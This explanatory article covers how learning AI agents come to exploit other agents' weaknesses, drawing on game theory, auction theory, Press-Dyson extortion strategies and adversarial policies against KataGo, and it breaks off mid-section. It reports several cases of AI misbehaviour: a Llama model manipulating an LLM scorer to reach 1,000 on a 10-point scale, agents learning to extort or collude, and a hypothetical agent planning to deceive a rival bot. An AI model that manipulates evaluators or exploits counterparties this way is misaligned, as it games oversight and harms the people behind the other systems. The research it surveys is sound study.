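# How deployed AI agents exploit each other's learned weaknesses without anyone intending it

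## What counts as one AI system exploiting another without intent?

Automated systems increasingly deal with each other: trading programs fill each other's orders, online shops' pricing software reacts to competitors' pricing software, and assistants built on language models have begun to negotiate and buy for their users. One system exploits another when it gains from the other's systematic error, at the other's expense. Sometimes a person plans this, but it is unintentional when nobody who built or runs the gaining system was trying to bring it about. This can happen when a system learns from experience and the behaviour that works best for it turns out to depend on another system's weakness.

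### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, such as a stock exchange's order book, a list of competitors' prices or an inbox, and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Some agents follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, such as "match the cheapest rival but never go below cost", while others learn. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward (such as the profit on a trade or the minutes a viewer watched) and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act and respond to the results. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tend to keep the word "agent" for more autonomous systems, though they grant that the border is unclear. The wider sense is more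 useful for describing exploitation, since a two-line pricing rule can lose money to a learning agent as easily as a sophisticated system can.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A policy may be written or learned, and it may involve chance. A shared environment is a market, platform, network or computer system in which one agent's actions change what other agents observe or earn. Agents in a shared environment receive rewards without being told where they come from. If a bot overpays every Friday afternoon, a learning agent in the same market may learn only that selling at that time pays well. The overpaying bot has a learned weakness if it picked up the habit in training or adaptation, and if the habit leaves it worse off once another agent responds.

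### Best response and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates how to measure this. Suppose a bot plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. An opponent who always makes the same move can expect these average scores per round:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
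| Paper | 50% | 25% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, meaning the policy that earns the most against a given, fixed policy of the other side. Against a balanced player, who makes each move a third of the time, every policy earns 0. The bot's exploitability is the difference: 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 a round. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the general form for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

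exploitability(σ) = b(σ) − v*

Here σ is the policy being examined, b(σ) is what a best response earns against it, and v* is what that opponent would earn in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

The balanced player is safe, but it also earns 0 against the rock-heavy bot. Taking the 0.25 means giving up balance, and a player who always plays paper loses every round to scissors, an exploitability of 1. The same tradeoff appears in much larger games, such as the board game Diplomacy. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), a bot built as a best response to one fixed policy beat that policy by more than the researchers' search-based bot did, but did worse when the two bots met.

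A policy is exploitable if another agent could gain by responding to it in a particular way, but it is exploited only when an agent has found that response. A policy can therefore stay highly exploitable for years without harming its owner. The Diplomacy researchers still had a practical reason to measure exploitability. If a bot does well, other players may copy its style, and once enough of them have, learning to beat that style becomes worthwhile. Because the game has more than two players, the researchers averaged how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else kept to the policy.

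In a large game, nobody can compute a policy's exact exploitability, because that requires searching the whole tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead froze the policy and trained an opponent against it. The trained opponent's winnings give a lower-bound estimate, since a better opponent might have won more.

Exploitation is harder to identify in markets, because both sides of a trade usually gain. Suppose a buying bot pays $90 for something worth $100 to the bot's owner, when a better policy would have got it for $80. The owner still gains $10, but the bot's error gave the seller an extra $10, and that extra $10 is the exploitation. Exploitation should therefore be measured against what the agent would have earned without the error, though outside simple games people can disagree about what that is.

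Current language models can be exploited at rock-paper-scissors because their moves are predictable. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model, trained only to continue text, won 34.4% of rounds and lost 49.4%. Meta's version with further training to follow instructions won 17.0% and lost 67.1%, a net loss of about half a point a round, twice that of the rock-heavy bot. The further training had made the model more predictable, especially after a win or a tie. But the program was given the move probabilities, so no agent had to discover the weakness.

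Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a lopsided version of matching pennies. One player, Row, wants to match and the other, Column, wants to mismatch. In one version Row earns $80 if both choose the first option (Top for Row, Left for Column), while every other prize is $10 or $20. In equilibrium Row should still choose Top only half the time, because Column can avoid a Row player who chases the $80 by choosing Right. With reasoning switched on, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies when the top prize was this large relative to the rest, and so did 96% of the people in the older experiment that Foster copied. If Row always plays Top and Column always answers Right, Row gets $10 instead of an equilibrium average of $18.75, and Column gets $20 instead of $15.

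Some of the weaknesses did not show up in the averages. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either option, the model Gemma 4, playing Row, chose whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had varied the order, so each option was chosen exactly half the time. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move. A random-number tool helped the models carry out odds that Foster prescribed, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose the odds themselves. The models made one-off choices with no live opponent, so Foster's results don't show whether another agent would learn to exploit these weaknesses.

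### Three tests of intent

In a hypothetical case, a shop sells refurbished laptops through an agent that learns from revenue. A wholesaler's buying bot raises its bids whenever listings become scarce. Over several weeks, the selling agent learns to withdraw half its listings each morning and restore them at noon, after the bids have risen.

If the shop's owner asked only for revenue, the shop did not aim at the wholesaler's bot, and that is enough to make the exploitation unintentional in the sense defined above.

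The shop may not have known at first that its agent was profiting from the wholesaler's losses, but someone may look at the sales records in week six, see where the money comes from and leave the agent running. Criminal law distinguishes two kinds of intent that Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts to software: direct intent, where the actor wants the result, and oblique intent, which covers side effects the actor foresees as nearly certain. According to *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), knowledge should be considered separately because a narrow notion of intent lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. An owner who keeps the agent running because of the wholesaler's losses has arguably begun to intend them directly.

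The hardest question is whether the agent itself represents the wholesaler's bot as something to use, and researchers do not agree on what intention in a machine would be. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a formal definition an open problem and recalls that a standard textbook's authors called the attempt "the road to hell". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a definition that can at least be tested. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends the payout, because he would not light the fire if the money were certain without it. He does not intend the loss of the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were certain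 to burn anyway.

In the laptop case, the experiment would hold the wholesaler's bids high whatever the selling agent does. If the agent then stops withdrawing listings, it was using the bot's reaction as a means to an end, and so intended that reaction under this definition. If it keeps withdrawing them every morning, it has only a habit that happened to be profitable. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a program that had learned a video game in which a coin was always at the far right. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still went to the right-hand end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Even an agent that uses the bot as a means need not intend the wholesaler's loss, which may be to the agent what Alice's car is to Bob.

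The three answers differ more often and more visibly with language-model agents, because these agents may write down their reasons. Suppose the shop's agent is a language model whose working notes include the line "their bot panics when stock looks low, so hide half until noon". The owner asked for revenue and never opened the notes. Nobody aimed at the wholesaler or knew what the agent was doing, yet in its notes the agent treats the other bot as a tool. Once the owner reads the notes, the second answer changes, even though the trades stay the same.

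In a small demonstration with GPT-4, Ward and colleagues found that the model's written reasons matched its behaviour. They told it to get a user to say "banana", added that the user would do so only after saying "monkey", and asked for its reasoning. GPT-4 named "monkey" as the first step and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. The same method gave a confusing result in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the added sentence may have changed how the model interpreted the text, or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Written reasons can also be hard to obtain. Foster notes that the companies behind the three commercial models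 return only summaries of the reasoning.

An experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes close to a real case. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain phrases can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When told that people would score the reviews, it never tried. The instructions did not ask for manipulation, so the request was not aimed at the scorer's weakness. But the experimenters had taught the model about that weakness and were watching for the result, so the answer to the question of knowledge is yes. The model tried manipulation only when it was told the scorer was a language model, which is some evidence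 for a yes on the third question too.

### What exploitation is often confused with

A deliberate attack can look identical to unintended exploitation from outside. Suppose an engineer at the shop studies the wholesaler's bot, notices how it reacts to scarcity, and writes the morning withdrawal into the code by hand. Every trade is the same as before, and only the engineer's intent is different. Trading records alone can't show that intent, so the evidence has to come from design documents, instructions and messages.

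Collusion harms outsiders. Suppose two shops' selling agents each learn that undercutting the other sets off a price war, and both settle at prices 15% above the old level. Both shops gain at their customers' expense. This too can happen without anyone intending it. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may collude simply because they learned that it was profitable.

A feedback loop between AI agents can grow without any agent gaining from it. If two repricing bots each set their price 5% above the other's, a used laptop might be listed at $11,000 by the weekend without anyone having bought it. The bots are reacting to each other's outputs and an error is growing, but neither has taken anything from the other. If a third agent then learned to trade against the runaway prices, there would be exploitation on top of the feedback loop, and each would need its own explanation. Investigators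 of real market crashes have faced the problem of separating the two.

Miscoordination happens between agents with the same goal. The shop runs two restocking agents. Both find that chargers are low and each orders a hundred, so two hundred arrive. The duplicate order is wasteful, but neither agent gains from the other's loss, because they share a goal and a loss to one is a loss to both.

### Where it sits among multi-agent risks

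The Cooperative AI Foundation's published taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues is a common reference point for failures among many agents. It has three failure modes. Miscoordination is when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict is when agents whose objectives differ but overlap fail to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. The taxonomy also has seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that lead to these failures: selection pressures (what training and users reward), information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (small changes spread through connected agents), destabilising dynamics (agents that adapt to each other run out of control), problems of commitment and trust, multi-agent security, and emergent agency. Hammond and colleagues call the seven "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive".

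Hammond and colleagues give exploitation no heading of its own, and their definition of conflict covers only part of it. They count an outcome as conflict when it falls short of the Pareto frontier, which means that someone could have done better without anyone doing worse. A pure transfer does not fall short. If the wholesaler pays $20 too much and the shop receives $20 more, no other division of the money would help one without hurting the other. Similarly, the bot that plays rock too often could lose forever without any conflict in this sense. Conflict begins when the wholesaler switches its bot off and good laptops go unsold, or when both sides start spending money on tricks and defences. The other cases can fit under the paper's risk factors, which include failures that come from agents' "incompetencies or vulnerabilities".

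Exploitation comes up under several of the seven factors that Hammond and colleagues describe. Under selection pressures, agents repeatedly exploit each other's weaknesses, and each loss forces the loser to repair the fault and often to gain a new ability. Developers use this effect on purpose when they train a game-playing system against itself, and Hammond and colleagues worry that it could continue among deployed systems with nobody in charge. Under commitment and trust, an agent that has bound itself to a generous and inflexible course can lose to others that adapt to it. Their example from outside AI is a restaurant chain's unlimited-shrimp offer, which press reports blamed for its bankruptcy. Under destabilising dynamics, they cite the 2010 flash crash, in which fast traders' exploitation of brief market imbalances played a part. Multi-agent security also covers weak agents, though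 mostly as targets of deliberate attack. Emergent agency, which concerns goals and abilities that only a group of agents has, is the factor least related to exploitation. In their discussion of ethics, Hammond and colleagues add that people with weaker agents may lose steadily to people with stronger ones, in ways that are hard for regulation to capture.

Network effects may have the most influence on how far a single weakness spreads. Hammond and colleagues expect a few underlying models to power many agents, which would then share faults as well as strengths. Foster argues that if a model's habits persist from one deployment to the next, what an opponent learns against one copy could help it against all the others, so learning a model's weaknesses becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

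## How does ordinary learning find another system's weakness, and how much can it take?

A learning agent can exploit another agent without having any representation of it, because it doesn't need to know where its rewards come from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them, including systems that earned high rewards through loopholes nobody had noticed. A learning agent can exploit another agent's bad habit in the same way.

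### How rewards lead to another agent's errors

Take the rock-paper-scissors bot that plays rock half the time, and put a learner opposite it that uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule that also goes by the name Hedge. The rule keeps a running total of what each move would have earned so far, and the chance of playing a move grows with its total:

probability of move i ∝ exp(η × total for move i)

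The learning rate η sets how strongly the rule reacts to past rewards. All totals start at zero, so at first the learner plays each move a third of the time. Against this bot, paper gains 0.25 a round on average and scissors loses as much, so after 100 rounds the totals will be about 25 for paper, 0 for rock and −25 for scissors. With η = 0.1, the learner then plays paper about 92% of the time and wins about 0.23 a round. The formula has no term for the bot, so the learner would behave the same way with a slot machine that had the same odds.

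Larger systems often learn the same way. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard method in which each agent maximises its own return, "treating the other agents as part of the environment". Such methods usually assume that the environment's behaviour stays fixed throughout training, but other agents change, partly in reaction to the learner. The learner may therefore keep trying to exploit an error that the other agent has already corrected. Following reward can also be a weakness in itself, because an agent that controls which of the learner's actions are rewarded can steer it towards almost any behaviour.

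### Weights, context and operators

Training can lead an agent to exploit another's errors by changing the first agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. If a pricing agent keeps training on its own sales after deployment, each update makes profitable behaviour a little more likely, including behaviour that pays only because a rival's bot handles it badly. This takes many interactions, but the change lasts, and the operator can copy it to every instance of the agent.

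An agent can also adapt without changing its weights. A language model does this when it picks up a pattern from earlier in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Weis and colleagues trained small networks to do this in 100-round games against opponents that followed simple rules with random settings. The networks weren't told which opponent they faced, so they had to infer its rule from its moves. After training, a network could work out an opponent's habits and settle on the best response within a single game. It lost what it had learned about that opponent when the game ended, but it could adapt to the next one in the same way.

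In some cases the operator does the learning, and the agents don't have to learn anything. Suppose a shop tries twelve versions of a selling agent for a month each and keeps the one with the highest revenue. If one version happens to list stock at hours when a wholesaler's bot overpays, the shop will probably keep it and may never find out why it did so well.

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar case. In its model, an optimizer (the player trying to exploit how the other side learns) faces an opponent that reacts only to how often the optimizer has recently played each action. The optimizer doesn't know which of several such rules the opponent uses, so it prepares one sequence of moves for each, tries them all, and increasingly repeats whichever gives the best results. In a long enough game, this gets it at least about half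 of the best possible payoff. The proof requires a neutral move that clears the opponent's memory and a list of possible rules drawn up in advance. A shop that tries out arbitrary versions has no such guarantee, though it may succeed by luck.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other, and game theorists long assumed that neither could force an unfair split.

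Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that do. Their extorter looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a certain probability. These are the probabilities for an extortion factor of 3:

| Previous round | Payoffs (extorter, opponent) | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Change from previous round | (extorter's payoff − 1) − 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1) |
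|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the change column, cooperation in the previous round counts as 1 and defection as 0. Each entry is the last column's entry divided by 26. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so the last column must average zero too. The extorter's average payoff therefore exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, however the opponent plays. Press and Dyson prove this with determinants, and also show that a longer memory would not help the opponent.

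If the opponent always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating and both get 1 a round. If the opponent always cooperates, the probabilities in the table imply that the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The opponent then averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, which is the most it can get, and the extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73. Compared with mutual cooperation, the opponent loses 1.09 a round and the extorter gains 0.73, so their combined payoff falls by 0.36.

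Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if it adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the extorter's score or strategy. The reward-following learners described above fit this definition. If one that always defects begins to cooperate after 1% of the rounds in which both players defected, its average score rises by about 0.01 a round. Press and Dyson did not prove that every path of small improvements ends in full cooperation, but they simulated many with an extortion factor of 5, and every one reached the maximum, 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the opponent. The extorter doesn't have to adapt during this process, so they advise it to leave its strategy running.

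An opponent that recognizes the extortion can defect, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extorter will settle for less. Defecting gains nothing if the extorter's policy is fixed, and people seem to act accordingly. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew that they faced a computer, the extorting program earned more than a generous one, and more than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. An extorter that is still learning is in a weaker position. According to *Outlearning extortioners*, "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

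### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson found their strategy with algebra, but Weis and colleagues showed that training on reward alone can also lead to extortion. They froze the weights of a network that had learned to adapt to its opponent within a game, then trained a new agent against only that network, again in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's tendency to adapt, pushing it into unfair cooperation and taking the larger share of the reward. The result held on average over ten training runs with different random seeds, and a second, more standard learning method gave similar results.

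Weis and colleagues predicted that the new agent would extort and designed the experiment to check, but nobody programmed it to do so. The frozen network was vulnerable because it looked for the best response to whatever it faced, which people usually want an agent to do, and the best response to an extorter is to give in.

When Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other, both moved towards cooperation instead. Within each game, each agent's pressure made the other cooperate more, and the weight updates then reinforced this. Agents also learned to cooperate from scratch when they played half their games against another learning agent and half against opponents with fixed random rules. But agents ended up defecting against each other when the researchers told them what kind of opponent they faced, or trained them only against another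 learning agent.

The lopsided result therefore depended on one side being able to train while the other could not. Language-model agents are often in this situation, because they adapt within each conversation but their weights usually stay fixed between releases. Weis and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to large language models because these also learn in context and train on varied data. Their experiments used small networks and one simple game, so this is still a guess.

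### Regret and the overpaying buyer

For some common learning rules, theory can put a number on how much another player can take. It starts from regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what its best single fixed action would have earned in hindsight:

regret = total reward of the best fixed action − total reward the learner earned

A no-regret learner is one whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the other side does. Multiplicative weights has this property with a suitable learning rate. Real bidders may behave this way too. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of ad auctions on Bing in which most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning.

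Regret compares the learner's results with what one fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the other side. This comparison ignores the possibility that the other side chose those moves because of how the learner reacts, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

Many no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning they almost never choose an action whose record so far is clearly worse than another's. A rule is γ-mean-based over T rounds if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT behind another's. The rule is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights is one example, and *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) lists several other widely used ones, such as ε-greedy, which chooses the action with the best record except for occasional random tries.

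Braverman and colleagues show how a seller can exploit a mean-based buyer. In their example, the seller offers one item each round, and its value to the buyer varies at random. The item is worth $0.25 half the time, $0.50 a quarter of the time and $1 a quarter of the time, for an average of $0.50. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $0.25 a round on average, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

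Now the seller offers two options instead. The buyer can bid $0 and get nothing, or bid $1 and get the item. In the first 600 rounds a $1 bid costs nothing. After that it costs the full $1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of its three values, and bids $1 for as long as the record for that option is positive:

| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Gain per round while free | Gain per round at $1 | Stops bidding $1 |
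|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 1/2 | +$0.25 | −$0.75 | at round 800 |
| $0.50 | 1/4 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 | only at the end |
| $1.00 | 1/4 | +$1.00 | $0 | never |

Between rounds 600 and 800 the buyer pays $1 every time, which brings in $200. In the last 400 rounds it pays $1 about half the time, for another $200. The seller earns $400 instead of $300. In a long game, a seller with more options and careful timing can take almost the whole $0.50 a round. Braverman and colleagues prove that one such scheme, fixed in advance, works for any distribution of the buyer's values.

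The buyer's no-regret guarantee held throughout. When its value was $0.50, it gained from the free items and then lost the same amount by overpaying, so it ended with the same total gain as a buyer who never bid. It would have done much better to stop at round 600. But it couldn't tell whether the expensive rounds would last or were temporary, and Braverman and colleagues point out that its bidding looks foolish only because we know how the example works.

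The scheme relies on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it. Many real auctions give buyers no reason to overbid, and a buyer that never overbids loses less. A seller who lowers the minimum price over time can still earn about $350 from such a buyer in this example. Braverman and colleagues also describe a better learning rule, in which the buyer checks whether it would have done better by acting as if its value were lower. Against a buyer that uses this rule, the seller can't earn noticeably more than it would with the fixed price.

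### The Stackelberg value as a ceiling

In other games, the counterpart of the $300 benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by openly committing to one strategy, possibly a random mix, when the other player responds in its own best interest. An optimizer that earns this much hasn't necessarily exploited an error, because it would have earned the same against a perfectly rational opponent. Any earnings above the Stackelberg value come from the way the other player learns.

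Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an optimizer can always get at least close to the Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner, under mild conditions on the game. It only has to keep playing something very close to its Stackelberg strategy until the learner settles on the best response. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, an optimizer can sometimes do better. Their example is this game, in which the optimizer picks the row (its payoff comes first in each cell):

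| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gets its highest payoff when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom most of the time, the learner chooses Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. The most the optimizer can get by committing to a fixed strategy, called the Stackelberg value of the game, is 0.

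The optimizer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second half. In the first half the learner prefers Left, which earns it a little, while Mid builds up a very poor record. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left's record soon falls below zero. Mid would now earn the learner 1 a round, but its record takes the whole second half to recover. Right then has the best record, so the learner plays it and the optimizer gets 2 a round. Over the whole game the optimizer averages about 1 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

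Again the learner has almost no regret, because no single action would have earned it more over the whole game. Its mistake shows up in swap regret, a stricter measure of how much the learner would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. In this game, playing Mid every time it played Right would have raised its payoff by 1 in nearly every round of the second half.

If a learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played Right, Right must have been close to the best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have swap regret. So the optimizer did no better in those rounds than it could have by committing to that average behaviour, which by definition earns at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true for every other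 action. Deng and colleagues also show that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to guarantee this limit when the learner has only two actions, or when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

How much an optimizer can take from a learner also depends on the market. Rubinstein and Zhao studied first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. If everyone knows what the item is worth to the learner, the optimizer can earn no more than the Stackelberg value, even against a mean-based learner. If the learner's valuation is private and changes from round to round, the optimizer can sometimes earn much more.

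Low swap regret is close to the minimum protection for games in general. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) notes that earlier work found it both necessary and sufficient, in a precise sense. The paper also describes a learner that has low ordinary regret over every stretch of the game, so it never falls far behind for long. In one small game, an optimizer still gets 1/2 per round from this learner, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3, by switching actions each time the learner has fully committed to one action.

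Budgets, which are common in online advertising, complicate this. A bidder with limited money can't guarantee low regret, because it doesn't know whether to spend now or save for later. Fikioris and colleagues give a learning algorithm that still limits the optimizer to a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, with a per-round error that becomes negligible over time. In earlier work, they found that a simple rule of the kind ad platforms use, which lowers bids after overspending and raises them after underspending, is also safe under a mild assumption about bidders' values.

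In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an optimizer can still make some extra profit against a good learner, because the learner takes time to adjust. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies how much a fully informed optimizer can exploit this delay. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) traces the extra profit to two sources, one that grows like 1/η and one that grows like ηT, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of rounds. With η = 1/√T, both grow like √T. For payoffs of around 1, that is roughly 100 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round.

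Cruder learners can lose more. Ahmadi and colleagues studied opponents that always play whatever would have done best so far, with no randomness, a rule that lacks the no-regret guarantee. In random games of 25 rounds, an optimizer that planned its moves against such an opponent gained substantially over the Stackelberg value when the players' interests were directly opposed, but little on average when their payoffs were unrelated. They suggest that games with unrelated payoffs often have outcomes that suit both players, which leaves less to gain from deception.

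### Exploiting a learner without knowing how it learns

Almost all of these results assume an optimizer that knows the learner's algorithm, and most assume it also knows the learner's payoffs. They show how much such an optimizer could take, but not that an ordinary learning agent would find the same strategy.

Even an informed planner may be unable to find the best strategy. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal strategy against multiplicative weights in every game. In the hard games, any efficient method falls short of the best strategy by at least a fixed amount per round. Their proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game where a good strategy would reveal a good tour. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend the result to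 a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that can randomise. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) finds that planning against a learner stays hard even in a class of games where an ordinary equilibrium is easy to compute.

These proofs give learners limited protection, because they concern the best strategy in worst-case games, and an agent can make a good profit without finding the best strategy. Efficient methods exist for many of the cases people care about, including the auctions above. When one side's gain is the other's loss, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an agent can get close to the optimum against a no-regret learner simply by playing the best response, in each round, to what the learner is currently doing.

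Outside such games, playing the best response each round can miss most of the available reward. In a two-action example from Ahmadi and colleagues, the optimizer can earn 1 a round by always choosing the action with the higher immediate reward. If it alternates between the actions instead, it earns nothing every other round, but the opponent's responses shift so that it collects a reward in the rounds between. That reward can be any size, and if it is 10, alternating earns an average of 5 a round. An agent that judges each action only by its immediate reward will never discover this, but one that learns from its total reward over a long stretch might. The new agent that Weis and colleagues trained learned this way, from its return over whole games.

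Theory from 2025 and 2026 has begun to drop the assumption of full knowledge. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't guarantee itself the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. This holds even if the optimizer has narrowed the payoffs to two possibilities, because some no-regret learners behave in a way that hides which one is correct. But if the optimizer also knows something about how the learner updates, it can sometimes infer the payoffs from the learner's reactions and then get the Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues prove this for two cases, one of which is a learner with only two actions whose payoff improves at every step. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies an optimizer that receives advice about the learner's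 algorithm. This advice can make a good strategy much easier to compute.

*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) comes closest to describing trial and error. Its optimizer doesn't know the payoffs of a mean-based learner and can only watch how the learner responds. Experimenting on such a learner is slow because it responds to the average of everything it has seen. After 1,000 rounds of one behaviour, it takes another 1,000 rounds of a new behaviour to move that average halfway towards the new behaviour. Earlier work showed that the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg value this way can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

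Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore have the optimizer make small changes to its behaviour, see how the learner reacts and keep the improvements. Under some technical assumptions, the optimizer reaches a point where no small change would help much, in a manageable number of rounds even for games with many actions. The number of rounds still grows exponentially with the precision required, which they prove is unavoidable. The optimizer's payoff at that point may also be far below the Stackelberg value, although the two are equal in one much-studied class of security games. The method uses more knowledge of the learner than ordinary trial and error does, because it is built for mean-based learners and maps out where their responses change.

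Theory shows that a plain reward-following agent will find an opponent's errors when they don't change and exploiting them brings immediate reward, as with the bot's preference for rock, but not yet that it will generally learn to extort an opponent or lure it into overpaying. The best evidence for more elaborate exploitation is the experiment by Weis and colleagues, in which the agent could play a frozen opponent repeatedly until it found what worked. This is harder in a real market, where opponents change and every failed attempt costs money.

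## What have experiments with game-playing agents shown?

Weis and colleagues froze one agent and trained a new one against it. Other researchers have used the same design on far stronger systems, including a superhuman Go program. Researchers usually call the frozen agent the victim, the new agent the adversary, and what the adversary learns an adversarial policy. The adversary plays against the victim repeatedly and gets a reward for winning.

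### Skill or provoked errors

An adversary that wins may simply be the better player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues test for this by checking whether the adversary loses to a third player that the victim beats. An adversary that was simply better than the victim would beat the third player too. They also track how much computing the adversary needed, since anyone could beat a Go program by training a similar one for longer.

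The first experiments of this kind used simulated robots. In 2020 Adam Gleave and others trained adversaries against humanoid figures that had learned a two-player contest by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues note that in such environments an adversary can often win just by getting the victim to change its movements slightly. But the humanoids played below human level, so they may have lost only because they weren't very good. Wang and colleagues therefore chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, as their target.

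### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Its number of visits is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits.

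The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could also run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would play, but it couldn't see the network's weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

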